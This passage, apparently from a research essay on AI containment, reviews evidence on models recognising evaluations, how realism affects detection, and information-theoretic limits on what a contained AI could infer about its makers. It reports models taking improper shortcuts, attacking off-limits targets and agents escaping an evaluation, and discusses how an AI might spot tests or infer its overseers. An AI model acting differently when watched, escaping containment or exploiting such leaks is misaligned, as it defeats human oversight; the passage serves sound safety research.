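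In other tests, models rarely remark that they are being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave 15 models cues about preferences, and 11 of them made such remarks less than 5% of the time under every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied whether models exploit loopholes in their tasks, and found that even leading models made such remarks extremely rarely.

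Researchers have tried to detect unspoken awareness of testing from a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports an attempt on six open models. A simple formula applied to one layer of each model separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The formula's score for a prompt also hardly predicted whether the model would remark on a test. The models may have recognised tests without saying so, but the formula may also have picked up differences that the models did not connect with testing, because the test prompts came from a benchmark about honesty and the real ones from public chats.

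Donnelly and colleagues tested methods for detecting, from a model's internal activity, whether it thinks it is being evaluated. They trained a copy of Qwen to add the symbol "§" to its answer whenever it thought it was in an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading its internal activity before the symbol appeared. None could reliably predict the symbol, even though this model relied on conspicuous cues. The fact that a model rarely remarks on being tested is therefore weak evidence that a disguise has worked, and no internal measurement is yet dependable enough to replace counting such remarks.

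### How much realism helps

The two main ways for testers to improve a disguise are to revise the material they invent and to replace some of it with real material.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried both methods with Petri, a tool in which one language model tests another by playing the user and making up the results of any tool calls. In the improved version, the first model wrote four candidates for every message. A copy of the tested model criticised each candidate, the first model revised it, and the copy chose the one that looked most like real use.

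To measure the effect, Ahlqvist and colleagues showed the model being tested two transcripts at a time, one from a Petri test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the Petri transcript about half the time.

| Model under test | Ordinary test judged more realistic | Revised test judged more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
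| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The revisions helped with every model, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still picked out the real transcript more than nine times in ten. For coding tests, the researchers also ran the model inside the software it runs in during real use, such as Claude Code, with the real instructions and tool descriptions. This raised the rate for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but left every other model at 3% or less. The two methods worked better together than either did alone.

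Making a test more realistic can also weaken it. The revised versions tended to move away from the behaviour they were meant to examine, especially with GPT-5.5, which considered the test's purpose in only about 9% of its criticisms. Cannell's final test, an arranged choice between power and sacrifice, would face the same trade-off.

OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding tasks came much closer to being indistinguishable from real use. GPT-5.6 Sol was shown pairs of versions of the same task, one real and one completed by Astra in simulation, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time. This is well above any rate in the table, although the judge and the kind of task were different. The rate was probably higher because OpenAI had to invent very little. The request, the conversation so far and most of the files were real, and the simulator could run code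 in a reconstruction of the original workspace.

Medium containment cannot use this method, because every real file or conversation would give the AI some information about the outside world. The test environments that current models are least likely to recognize as tests are therefore also the ones that reveal the most about that world.

### Whether noticing changes what a model does

Telling a model that it is in a test can change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that offered an improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.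 The experimenter calls the work very tentative, and the comparison uses a single environment. It shows that Fable 5.2 can act on being told that it is in a test, but not how often the model works this out by itself.

Experiments on awareness that arises without such a line, several of which Donnelly and colleagues summarise, have had conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) inserted or removed thoughts about being tested in models' reasoning, and this changed how often the models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) did something similar with open models and found small effects at most. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) adjusted models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of a test. This changed the models' safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several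 measures of awareness across 37 open models and found that only one of 15 correlations was significant. A model that is good at spotting tests therefore does not necessarily act differently in them.

Laboratories' own figures don't settle the question either. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading internal activity review transcripts of behavioural tests. In 43% of them, awareness of a test appeared to be connected to something the model chose to do, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), another LessWrong post, objects that Anthropic does not report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

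On the simulated coding tasks, Astra's actions drew 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested could explain this difference. When it excluded every task on which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, the difference was about 57%. Awareness stated in Astra's reasoning therefore does not explain the difference, though unstated awareness still could.

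Suspecting that an environment is simulated can also make a model behave worse, since harm in a simulation has no victims. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tasks, Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets that were off limits, and the Institute could not tell how far its doubts about the environment had influenced it. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. But the Institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping their limits. A test environment can also fail to contain a model. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a summary of work by METR and Redwood Research, describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI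 agents in an evaluation reached systems outside it.

Some testers have stopped relying on results that a model's awareness of being tested might have affected. Anthropic said it withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often said that it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator later declined to assess the alignment of a leading model for a similar reason. Apollo Research concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen in Astra were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had only three days for testing.

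### From finished models to an AI raised in a virtual world

All of these models already knew about the human world, which makes it easier to spot clues that an environment is a test. Suppose testers invent a company whose shared mailbox contains only the eight messages needed to uncover a fraud, with nothing about holidays or a broken printer. A model that has read thousands of real emails may find this suspiciously tidy. An AI raised in a world where every mailbox was like that would have no reason to think it odd.

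Evaluation awareness means distinguishing tests from real use. A language model has read descriptions of both, but an AI living in Cannell's fantasy world would know only one kind of situation, so it would also lack the categories needed to make the distinction.

Some evidence suggests that this background knowledge affects results. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), cited by Donnelly and colleagues, found that training a model on knowledge about evaluations may make it behave more safely in them, even if it never mentions being tested. The reverse experiment would be more useful for containment. Researchers could measure whether models trained without general discussion of AI, like those of Tice and colleagues, are worse at recognising tests.

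A virtual world is also easier to make convincing in one respect, because it only has to be consistent with itself, while a test for a language model has to match a real world that the model knows well. The poor results with Petri therefore do not show that people would fail to build a convincing world for an AI that had never seen ours.

In other respects, designers would find it harder to disguise a simbox than a current test. Each Petri test in the experiments with revised messages lasted at most 30 turns, whereas an AI in a simbox would spend its whole life there and could repeat an experiment as often as it liked. An error that a language model overlooks in a short conversation, such as a tool that gives slightly different answers to the same request, could become obvious after years of observation.

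## How much a very capable mind could learn from very little data

The designers of a virtual world could respond to this danger by showing the AI as little as possible. How well that would work depends on how much a mind far more capable than ours could infer from very little data. Babcock and colleagues leave this question open. They doubt that human intuition is a good guide to the answer, and they consider the existing theory, for which they cite a 1964 paper by Ray Solomonoff, insufficient to answer practical questions. They mention two opposing views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has speculated that a superintelligence could learn much about how the world works from very little data. Dileep George, who co-founded the AI company Vicarious, has argued that acquiring knowledge takes a great deal of gradual observation.

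They give no reference for George's argument. In an essay for the World Economic Forum, *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us* (2016), George makes a different argument, that people will create human-level AI slowly, through many publicly visible steps. This is about how long the research will take, and an AI that took decades to build could still learn very quickly once it existed.

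The LessWrong post *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* is closer to the view that Babcock and colleagues attribute to George. It argues that everything a mind learns has to build on what it already knows, so a mind that starts from nothing can learn only so fast. One reader objected that people don't need much of a head start, since human DNA holds less than a gigabyte. A developer might build a similar amount of knowledge into an AI, and in medium containment someone would then have to check it for embedded clues too.

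### A message from the stars

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a short story that includes an argument. It is set in a world like ours, except that the average IQ is 140 on our scale and potential Einsteins are one in a thousand instead of one in a million. One day, stars across the galaxy begin to change in brightness, one per second as seen from Earth. Each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, so astronomers can record the changes as a string of bits.

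Nobody explains the code, but it has obvious regularities. The bits fall into groups of 32, each containing four 8-bit numbers. After 16,384 bits, the sequence starts to repeat approximately, as the rows of a picture would. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte, have arrived. They form a grid of 512 by 256 cells with four numbers in each.

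After years of work, two theories remain. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, where three dimensions behave differently from the other two. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, in which simple rules update each cell according to its neighbours. To avoid theories that merely fit data people have already seen, researchers show brilliant students only the first 32 rows and check how well their models predict the other 224.

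A second picture arrives ten years after the first. Its first 128 bits are enough to show that it fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects and looks nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. The third picture shows how the movements are changing, which forces a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as expected.

Much later, the pictures show creatures with tentacles trying to teach people the word "rock". Humanity concludes that it is living in a simulation on the creatures' computers. It works out their psychology, pretends to be stupid, persuades them to give it internet access and takes control of their world. This takes three of the creatures' days, or half a billion human years, from when they begin speaking to people.

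Humans here represent a contained AI, and the aliens represent its careless makers. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might rank Newton's older theory higher. If the first frame showed a bent blade of grass, the AI might think of general relativity from that frame alone.

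The story can't show that such inferences are possible, because its author decides which theories succeed. It also gives its scientists advantages that a contained AI need not have. The pictures show the aliens' real world, and the aliens want people to understand them. Designers of a virtual world would avoid giving an AI either advantage, but they would find it harder to deny it time to think, which the scientists also have. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person could do ten years' worth of human thinking about one frame in about five minutes.

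### What one bit can rule out

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a given amount of data. One more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the probability that the observer still gives to hypotheses the data have not contradicted.

Suppose each remaining hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next bit, and hypotheses with 90% of the probability predict a 1. If a 1 arrives, it rules out the other 10%. If a 0 arrives, it rules out 90%, but the observer gives that only a 10% chance. On average, the bit will rule out 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%. This average is highest, at 50%, when the two predictions are equally likely.

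If each bit halves the possibilities, twenty bits can single out one from about a million. The first picture in the story has more than four million bits. Yudkowsky warns against assuming that a limit must be modest, and points out that the power of an exploding star is limited too.

*That Alien Message* describes two conditions that limit how much an observer can learn from a message. A repetitive message conveys no more than its compressed version, and a bit conveys nothing about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across all the worlds the observer considers possible. Containment depends on this lack of correlation, because even a large virtual world could in principle reveal nothing about its makers, and a small one could reveal a great deal. Yudkowsky would also bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will ever come close to fully using its data.

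### Solomonoff induction

Babcock and colleagues cite Solomonoff induction, a theory that describes an ideal reasoner that makes full use of its data. The reasoner treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. It predicts the next bit in three steps.

1. Choose a programming language in which programs are strings of bits and no complete program is the beginning of another. Give each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. This is the chance of typing that program by flipping a coin for every bit, and it serves as the reasoner's prior.
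2. Run all the programs and discard every one whose output contradicts the data so far.
3. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print a 1 next, and divide by the weight of all the remaining programs that print another bit. The result is the probability that the next bit is a 1.

Suppose there were only three programs and the data were 01010101. The table gives each program's share of the total weight before and after the reasoner sees these eight bits.

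| Program | Length | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 8 bits | 79.5% | 0% |
| Print 01 over and over | 10 bits | 19.9% | 97.0% |
| Print 01 four times, then 1 forever | 15 bits | 0.6% | 3.0% |

The shortest program starts with most of the weight, but the second bit rules it out. The other two fit the data equally well, so the preference for the simpler one comes entirely from the prior. The 10-bit program is five bits shorter than the 15-bit one, so it has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight, and the reasoner gives a 97% chance that the next bit is a 0.

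The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest program that produces them is about as long as the list of results. For a source that is partly random, the complexity is the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities.

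Solomonoff later proved a limit on the ideal reasoner's errors. The error at each step is the squared difference between the probability the reasoner gives to a 1 and the probability the true source gives. However long the data continue, the expected total error is at most (ln 2 / 2) × K, or about 0.347 × K, where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the source. For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 347. Someone who always said 50% about a source with no randomness would have an error of 0.25 at each step, and their total would pass 347 in fewer than 1,400 bits.

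The proof is short when the source isn't random. The true program starts with a weight of 2 to the minus K, and the reasoner never discards it. All the programs together start with a weight of at most 1, and this total halves each time the reasoner gives the correct next bit a probability of only 50%. That can happen at most K times, because the total can't fall below the true program's weight. More generally, if q is the probability the reasoner gives to the correct bit, the sum of −ln q over all the bits is at most K × ln 2. The squared error (1 − q)² is never more than half of −ln q, which gives the limit above.

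No computer can carry out the procedure exactly. Some programs run forever without printing another bit, and no general method can identify all of them, so the reasoner cannot always tell whether a program will eventually print output that matches the data or print nothing more. A real machine could stop each program after a fixed time, but it might stop the right one too early.

It could not try all the programs either. One LessWrong commenter imagined every atom in the universe testing a program each nanosecond for 100 billion years. Together, they would finish testing only the programs of up to about 45 bytes. A real superintelligence would have to find good hypotheses by some cleverer method, and the theorem does not establish how good such a method could be.

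The choice of programming language is another difficulty when data are scarce. A theory that takes 1,000 bits to write in one language might be a single built-in command in another. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so the choice matters less as data accumulate. But the translation program may be longer than all the data the reasoner has seen, and then the reasoner's conclusions depend mostly on the language it started with.

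### Why good prediction is not knowledge of the outside

The theorem is about predicting more of the same data, so it guarantees nothing about things that leave no trace in the data. Suppose an AI sees only the moves of chess games. One hypothesis is that a program in London chooses the moves, and another is that the same program runs in Montreal. If both predict exactly the same moves, no number of games will change the odds between them. The AI may predict nearly every move correctly without learning where the computer is.

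The ideal reasoner's prior might still favour one city, but because that city has a shorter description in some programming language, not because of any evidence. An AI is in the same position with a monitoring password that its makers chose at random, as long as nothing it observes depends on the password.

Yudkowsky describes how an ideal reasoner could learn about the world outside its containment. It could simulate every universe with simple physics, look for those that contain an observer receiving exactly its data, and see what else those universes have in common. If most of the probability fell on universes in which somebody had built the observer's world, the reasoner would conclude that its own world had probably been built, even if it had never seen a builder.

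The ideal reasoner probably would not reach that conclusion about a chess program. A program that simulates a whole universe also has to specify where in that universe the data appear. That could take far more bits than the rules of chess and a method for choosing moves, in which case the explanation without an outside world would get most of the weight. A virtual world full of arbitrary details is more likely to lead the reasoner to infer an outside world. If it contained an English dictionary, for example, a program would have to either list the words or simulate the people who invented them, and simulating a history of English speakers might take fewer bits.

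### The falling apple

In a 2023 reply to the claim about the apple, a computational physicist who writes as titotal read it as saying that a superintelligence would think Newton's theory of gravity very likely after three frames, and general relativity fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass. Yudkowsky's wording is weaker, requiring only that the AI be considering general relativity. titotal answered that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the right equations, and that what matters is whether the AI could use the knowledge to achieve something.

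titotal agrees that the first few frames would be very informative. If an apple turns slightly between two frames, the marks near its centre move further than those near its edge, while some marks vanish on one side and new ones appear on the other. From this, an AI could infer a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame would let it see acceleration. But the returns fall quickly, since frame 21 tells it hardly anything that it had not learned from the first 20. Extra pixels can be just as redundant, because a very expensive camera in a dark room with its lens cap on records no more than a cheap one.

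In Newton's theory, all masses attract one another, but a video of falling apples doesn't show this either. Two apples falling side by side move downwards at the same rate, and neither visibly approaches the other. titotal calculates the attraction between two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart, but gives an acceleration about ten times too low, apparently by copying the force without dividing it by the mass. The table compares titotal's figures with corrected ones for apples in a vacuum with no other forces.

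| Quantity | titotal's figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Force on each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons |
| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
| Distance each moves in 10 seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until they collide | 5 days | About 30 hours |

The apple claim remains implausible despite the mistake. If each pixel of the webcam covers a millimetre, a movement of 1.3 nanometres is about 1/750,000 of a pixel. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, which is billions of times stronger than the pull of the other apple. Averaging over many videos might not help, because two apples side by side could also change the airflow in a way that draws them together, and an AI that could only watch would have no way to separate the two effects. To measure the attraction between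 objects in a laboratory in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish built an apparatus with very heavy balls and an enclosure to keep out moving air.

Several other theories would fit the video equally well. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in a spaceship that is steadily accelerating. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. Even if the AI guessed that this object existed, it could not easily tell how the pull changes with distance, because the Earth's gravity changes by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall. The classic evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory is subtler still, such as an extra shift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

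titotal's case is convincing against the idea that three frames could establish the laws of physics, but less so against Yudkowsky's actual wording. Einstein began his work on general relativity by noticing that a person in a closed room could not tell gravity from steady acceleration. If a superintelligence noticed the same ambiguity in the video, it would have a reason to think of general relativity, though not yet to believe it. For containment, an unproven idea about the outside world is less dangerous than knowledge, but it isn't harmless. An AI could keep the idea in mind and wait for the few bits of evidence that would confirm it.

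Finally, titotal reveals that the two example pictures in the post are computer-generated. The apple comes from an animation and the grass from a project in Blender, a 3D graphics program, and neither used Newton's law of gravity or general relativity. An AI that derived either theory from the pictures would have been wrong about how they were made. Similarly, an AI in a virtual world that studies falling objects learns the rules its designers wrote, which may simply make things accelerate downwards at a constant rate. It cannot assume that the designers live under the same rules.

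### Replies to titotal

LessWrong readers made several good objections. One argued that an ideal reasoner should judge a theory by how briefly it can be stated, not by how easy it is to calculate with. General relativity is hard to calculate with, but its main equation is short, and it might seem about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind that already knew the necessary geometry. titotal replied that Einstein had other evidence that made the theory natural, including the laws of electricity and magnetism, which an AI with three frames would lack. The reader did not defend the claim about three frames and thought it might be overstated.

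Other readers looked for evidence in the light instead of the fall. A real photograph contains shadows, coloured fringes from the lens and distorted images in drops of water. An AI might use these to work out how light behaves, and from there work out electromagnetism and relativity. titotal agreed that it could learn something this way, but pointed out that a webcam records only three numbers for each point, the amounts of light that passed through red, green and blue filters. These are not enough to reconstruct the full spectrum, and the AI would not know what the filters were.

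One reader guessed that the main theories of modern physics would fit in less than a kilobyte of code. A few images can contain megabytes, so on this view they provide more than enough data to identify the laws. Another reader replied that the laws are only a small part of what a program needs to predict an image. The program must also specify that there is a camera, where it is pointing and what an apple looks like. An ideal reasoner might therefore prefer slightly more complicated laws if they made the rest of the program shorter.

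If the shortest full description of the source is a million bits long, Solomonoff's limit allows a total squared error of about 347,000. The first picture in the story has 4,194,304 bits, so the error could average about 0.08 per bit. That is a third of the error from always predicting 50% for a source with no randomness. So the theorem guarantees even the ideal reasoner only modest success on one picture of a complicated world.

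The most important reply for virtual worlds is that an AI shown a picture can infer that somebody made the picture, built the AI and decided to show it the picture. Most conceivable laws of physics would presumably not produce anyone who could do this, so the AI could give more weight to those that would. Even an animated apple suggests that its animators know of round red objects and find them worth drawing. Designers can replace the apple with something less familiar, but the AI would still have evidence that it exists.

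That evidence is very general, however. It might suggest a universe old and stable enough for intelligent life, but a contained AI could not learn from it what its testers were looking for or how to influence them. For that, the AI would need data that depended on the particular people and equipment around it.

### A contest to decode an alien file

In June 2022, a LessWrong user ran a contest to test the idea behind the story. Readers received a binary file and an invented backstory in which a friend at NASA had sent them a possible message from aliens. They had two weeks to describe the process that had generated the file, and could work together. They found the exact program in two days.

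The file contained 2,095 numbers. The program that made it starts with the list 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, then reads from the beginning and adds numbers to the end. At each step, it reads the next two numbers, x and y. If either is greater than 2 or less than −2, it adds half of x and moves forward one place. Otherwise, it adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x, and moves forward two places. The first pair is 1.3 and 2.1, so the program adds 0.65. The next is 2.1 and −0.5, so it adds 1.05. Then it reads −0.5 and 0.65, and adds 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

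Readers solved it by noticing one pattern at a time. One recognised that each block of 64 bits was a number in the format most computers use for decimals. Others saw that many numbers appeared next to their negatives, which came from x − y and y − x. The eventual winner noticed that some numbers were half of an earlier one, found the remaining rules by experiment and posted a program of fewer than 20 lines that reproduced the file exactly.

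This is a small practical example of Kolmogorov complexity. The file is 16,760 bytes, and zip compression reduces it to only about 10,000. The winner's program is just a few hundred characters long because readers worked out the process that had produced the data, whereas zip only uses some of the repetition in the data.

The contest was much easier than the problem in the story. The numbers were in a format the readers already knew, and the file contained the program's whole run, without noise. A recording of the real world is usually a small, noisy sample of a much larger process. The organiser concluded that the puzzle had been a little too easy, and advised anyone repeating it to use a stranger format and leave some of the program's data out of the file.

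The organiser also noted that it would be trivial to make such a puzzle nearly impossible by using a cryptographic random-number generator, a short program that turns a secret starting value into bits that look random. With a starting value of 256 bits, the complexity of the output might be only a few thousand bits, so Solomonoff's ideal reasoner would soon predict it almost perfectly. A real computer that had to guess the starting value would face about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. A problem that is easy for the ideal reasoner can therefore be out of reach for any machine that could exist, including a superintelligence.

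The contest grew out of an argument about whether anyone could decode an unfamiliar file without outside help. A participant in that argument distinguished a file's structure from its meaning. Someone might discover that every twentieth byte begins a new record and that one number in each record changes slowly, but not know whether the number is a pressure or a temperature. Engineers who decode unknown formats usually settle such questions by changing a setting in the software that writes the file and seeing which bytes change. An AI in a virtual world can experiment in this way on everything inside that world, but not on its makers unless they respond to what it does.

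Even so, a careful reader of the contest file could infer from its first few numbers that the author of the supposedly alien message probably counted in tens. The starting values 1.3 and 2.1 are short in decimal, but in binary, which computers use, their digits repeat forever and the computer has to round them off. A being that counted in twos would have little reason to choose them.

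## Heavy containment: what a guarantee of isolation would have to say

Nobody knows how much a superintelligence could infer from a little data. Heavy containment would avoid this question by limiting what there is to infer. As Babcock and colleagues describe the guarantee, a full description of the virtual world must not contain enough information to deduce anything significant about the world outside. They give no formula, so anyone trying to prove the guarantee would first have to define "enough information" and "significant" exactly. One way to do this is with information theory, the mathematics of messages and uncertainty that Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s.

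### A definition in bits

Let V be the full description of the virtual world, including the AI's program, its computations and everything that happens to it. Let S be the facts to hide, such as who built the AI, what hardware it runs on and what its testers are looking for. The guarantee is then

I(V; S) ≤ ε,

where ε is the small number of bits that the developers are willing to reveal. I(V; S) is the mutual information between V and S, or how many bits knowing one tells you, on average, about the other. It equals H(S) − H(S | V). H(S) is the uncertainty about the hidden facts before anyone looks at the virtual world, and H(S | V) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who has read the full description.

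Suppose the only hidden fact is which of eight equally likely companies made the AI's chips. The uncertainty is 3 bits, because three yes/no questions would settle it. If the virtual world always narrows the choice to two companies, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 2 bits. If the probability of each virtual world is the same whichever company made the chips, the mutual information is zero.

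The calculation needs probabilities, so it cannot start from the name of the actual chip maker alone. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in Shannon's theory an object that is not random contains no information. The developers therefore have to describe a range of laboratories that might have built the virtual world, give each a probability, and work out how their worlds would have differed. The result is only as good as that range. If every laboratory in the range counts in tens, the calculation will show no leak of that fact, even if the AI could infer it from the first page of V.

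### Why the limit holds at any level of intelligence

A limit on V is also a limit on the AI, because the AI computes all its conclusions from V. If C stands for those conclusions, then

I(C; S) ≤ I(V; S).

This is the data processing inequality. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, list it among the properties that any good measure of leaked information should have. For mutual information, the proof is short. There are two ways to divide up what V and C together reveal about S:

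I(V, C; S) = I(V; S) + I(C; S | V) = I(C; S) + I(V; S | C).

The term I(C; S | V) is the information about S that the conclusions add for someone who already has the full description. It is zero because the AI worked out C from V alone. The term I(V; S | C) cannot be negative, so I(C; S) cannot exceed I(V; S).

This proof holds however the AI gets from V to C. The AI may think for a second or a billion years, use undiscovered methods, or choose between ideas at random. If the virtual world leaves two chip makers equally likely, even an ideal reasoner using Solomonoff induction would name the right one only half the time.

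The inequality can seem to rule out learning that does happen. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone, without seeing any human games. The rules and the learning method are both short, so standard information theory implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. They explain that the standard measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who would see every consequence of the rules at once. A real machine has to work out the consequences, and gains usable knowledge by doing so. Finzi and colleagues propose a new measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

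This does not weaken the argument for containment, because the limit applies only to information about S. AlphaZero's discoveries are about its games, and it would not learn who its programmers were by playing more. An AI could therefore become extremely capable in a perfectly isolated world.

This does make the definition stricter than it needs to be for a real machine. If the virtual world contained a long staff list encrypted with a short key, Shannon's measure would count most of the list as revealed, though a real AI probably could not read it. Developers could adopt a weaker guarantee that considers only feasible computations, but it would rest on the unproven assumption that certain problems are hard, and a superintelligence is the adversary most likely to find an easier way to solve them.

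### What the description has to include

The proof fails if anything connected with S reaches the AI without appearing in V, so Babcock and colleagues want all the AI's computations to run inside the virtual world.

The alternative, which Chalmers described in 2010, is to simulate a world with fairly simple physics and run its inhabitants' minds as separate programs, as most virtual worlds do today. This is more efficient than building the minds out of simulated matter. But when the inhabitants examined their own bodies, they would presumably find no brains, and Chalmers expects that they would come to believe that mind and body are separate. That belief would be correct, and it would be an embedded clue. A description of the landscape and its physics would also leave out the programs for the minds. The developers could add those programs to V, but they would then have to show that the programs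 reveal nothing about S either.

Current language models fail this requirement because their weights are part of V. The AI would have to start with little more than a learning method, as AlphaZero did.

V also has to include everything people do to the world while it runs. If a human judge scores the AI's conduct and the AI receives the score, the AI learns something about the judge. Each yes/no decision that reaches the AI can reveal up to one bit. A single interruption can reveal more if the AI can tell when it happened, since choosing one moment out of a million can convey about 20 bits. The guarantee also requires proofs about hardware and software showing that the real computer does not affect the AI in ways that V omits.

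Even choosing a world can leak information. Suppose the developers generate 1,024 worlds at random, look through them and run the one they like best. Although each world is unrelated to the developers, their choice can reveal up to 10 bits about them, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. To avoid this, they would have to run the first world they generated, even if they found it dull.

### The people who wrote the generator

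Developers who choose the world at random still have to write the program that turns a random seed into terrain, creatures and laws of nature. The seed could be a million coin flips, which are independent of the developers. If the calculation treats the program as fixed, the mutual information between V and S is exactly zero.

That zero is misleading, because other people would have written a different generator. Suppose a generator draws the strength of gravity and the length of the day at random, but always produces a world with a single sun and animals with two eyes. An AI that sees only one of these worlds cannot be sure which features came from the random seed, but a very capable one might guess that the single sun and the two eyes came from the generator's makers. If we treat the generator as fixed, we compare only the worlds that one laboratory could have produced. To find out what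 a world reveals about its makers, we would have to compare all the generators that different laboratories might have written, and nobody could list them, let alone give each a probability.

Kolmogorov complexity avoids the need for such a list, because it applies to individual objects. If K(x) is the complexity of x, the algorithmic mutual information between x and y is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y).

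This is the number of bits saved by writing one program that produces both objects instead of a separate program for each. If a virtual world contains the staff list in some disguised form, a program that has produced the world needs only a few more instructions to produce the list, so the saving is large. The survey *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) explains that the average of this quantity over random objects is close to Shannon's mutual information.

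*Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (Vereshchagin, 2019) proves three results that bear on containment. They concern infinite sequences of bits, and each holds up to a constant that depends on the choice of programming language.

1. Processing a sequence with a program can increase its information about something else by at most the length of that program. This replaces the data processing inequality, and it is another reason to count the AI's own program as part of the world.
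2. A sequence that a program computes without any other input shares at most as many bits with anything else as there are in the shortest version of the program.
3. Random data is unlikely to contain information about any particular thing. The probability that it adds t bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵗ.

A world produced by a 1,000-bit program can therefore reveal only about 1,000 bits about its makers, however large it grows and however long it runs. The choice of program does reflect its makers, but only within this limit. Adding a random seed hardly changes the limit, because the chance that a million coin flips reveal 20 more bits about the makers is at most about one in a million.

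But 1,000 bits is only 125 bytes, about the length of a sentence of English. Some interesting worlds are nearly that simple. In Conway's Game of Life, which Finzi and colleagues discuss, a few rules for switching cells on and off produce moving objects that interact in predictable ways. But the program also has to include the AI's learning method and some situation worth testing it in. If the whole program takes a megabyte, the limit is 8 million bits, enough for a long book about the laboratory. The limit would be useless for a fantasy world like the one Cannell proposes, with history and philosophy written by people.

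The actual leak might be far smaller than the limit, since most of a large generator may describe details such as how to draw grass. This is hard to prove, because one would have to show that no surprisingly short program produces both the world and the hidden facts, which means proving a lower limit on the complexity of the two together. An upper limit is easy to prove by exhibiting a program that produces both, but Gregory Chaitin discovered a barrier to proving lower limits. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), every formal theory has some number k such that "the complexity of this string is greater than k" is true of all but finitely many strings, but the theory cannot prove it of any of them.

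*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) roughly estimates that k is at most 100,000 bits for the usual foundations of mathematics. A sequence of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity above k, but nobody can prove this for a particular sequence. Developers can therefore prove isolation for a simple world by showing how short its program is, but no general method can prove that a complex world is unrelated to ours.

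A purely mathematical domain may be a partial exception. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 1984) proposes as a physical principle that sequences specified by mathematics are independent of sequences produced by physical processes. Levin's later paper *Forbidden Information* makes this more exact by postulating that if one sequence takes n bits to define mathematically and another takes k bits to locate in the physical world, the two share at most n + k bits of information, plus a small constant. This covers sequences that no program can compute, such as the set of all true statements of arithmetic. An AI that somehow knew all of those statements would still know very little about the people who built its theorem prover. But this is a postulate, not a theorem, and it does not cover a library of proofs that people have selected,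 because the selection is a physical process.

### Which bits are significant

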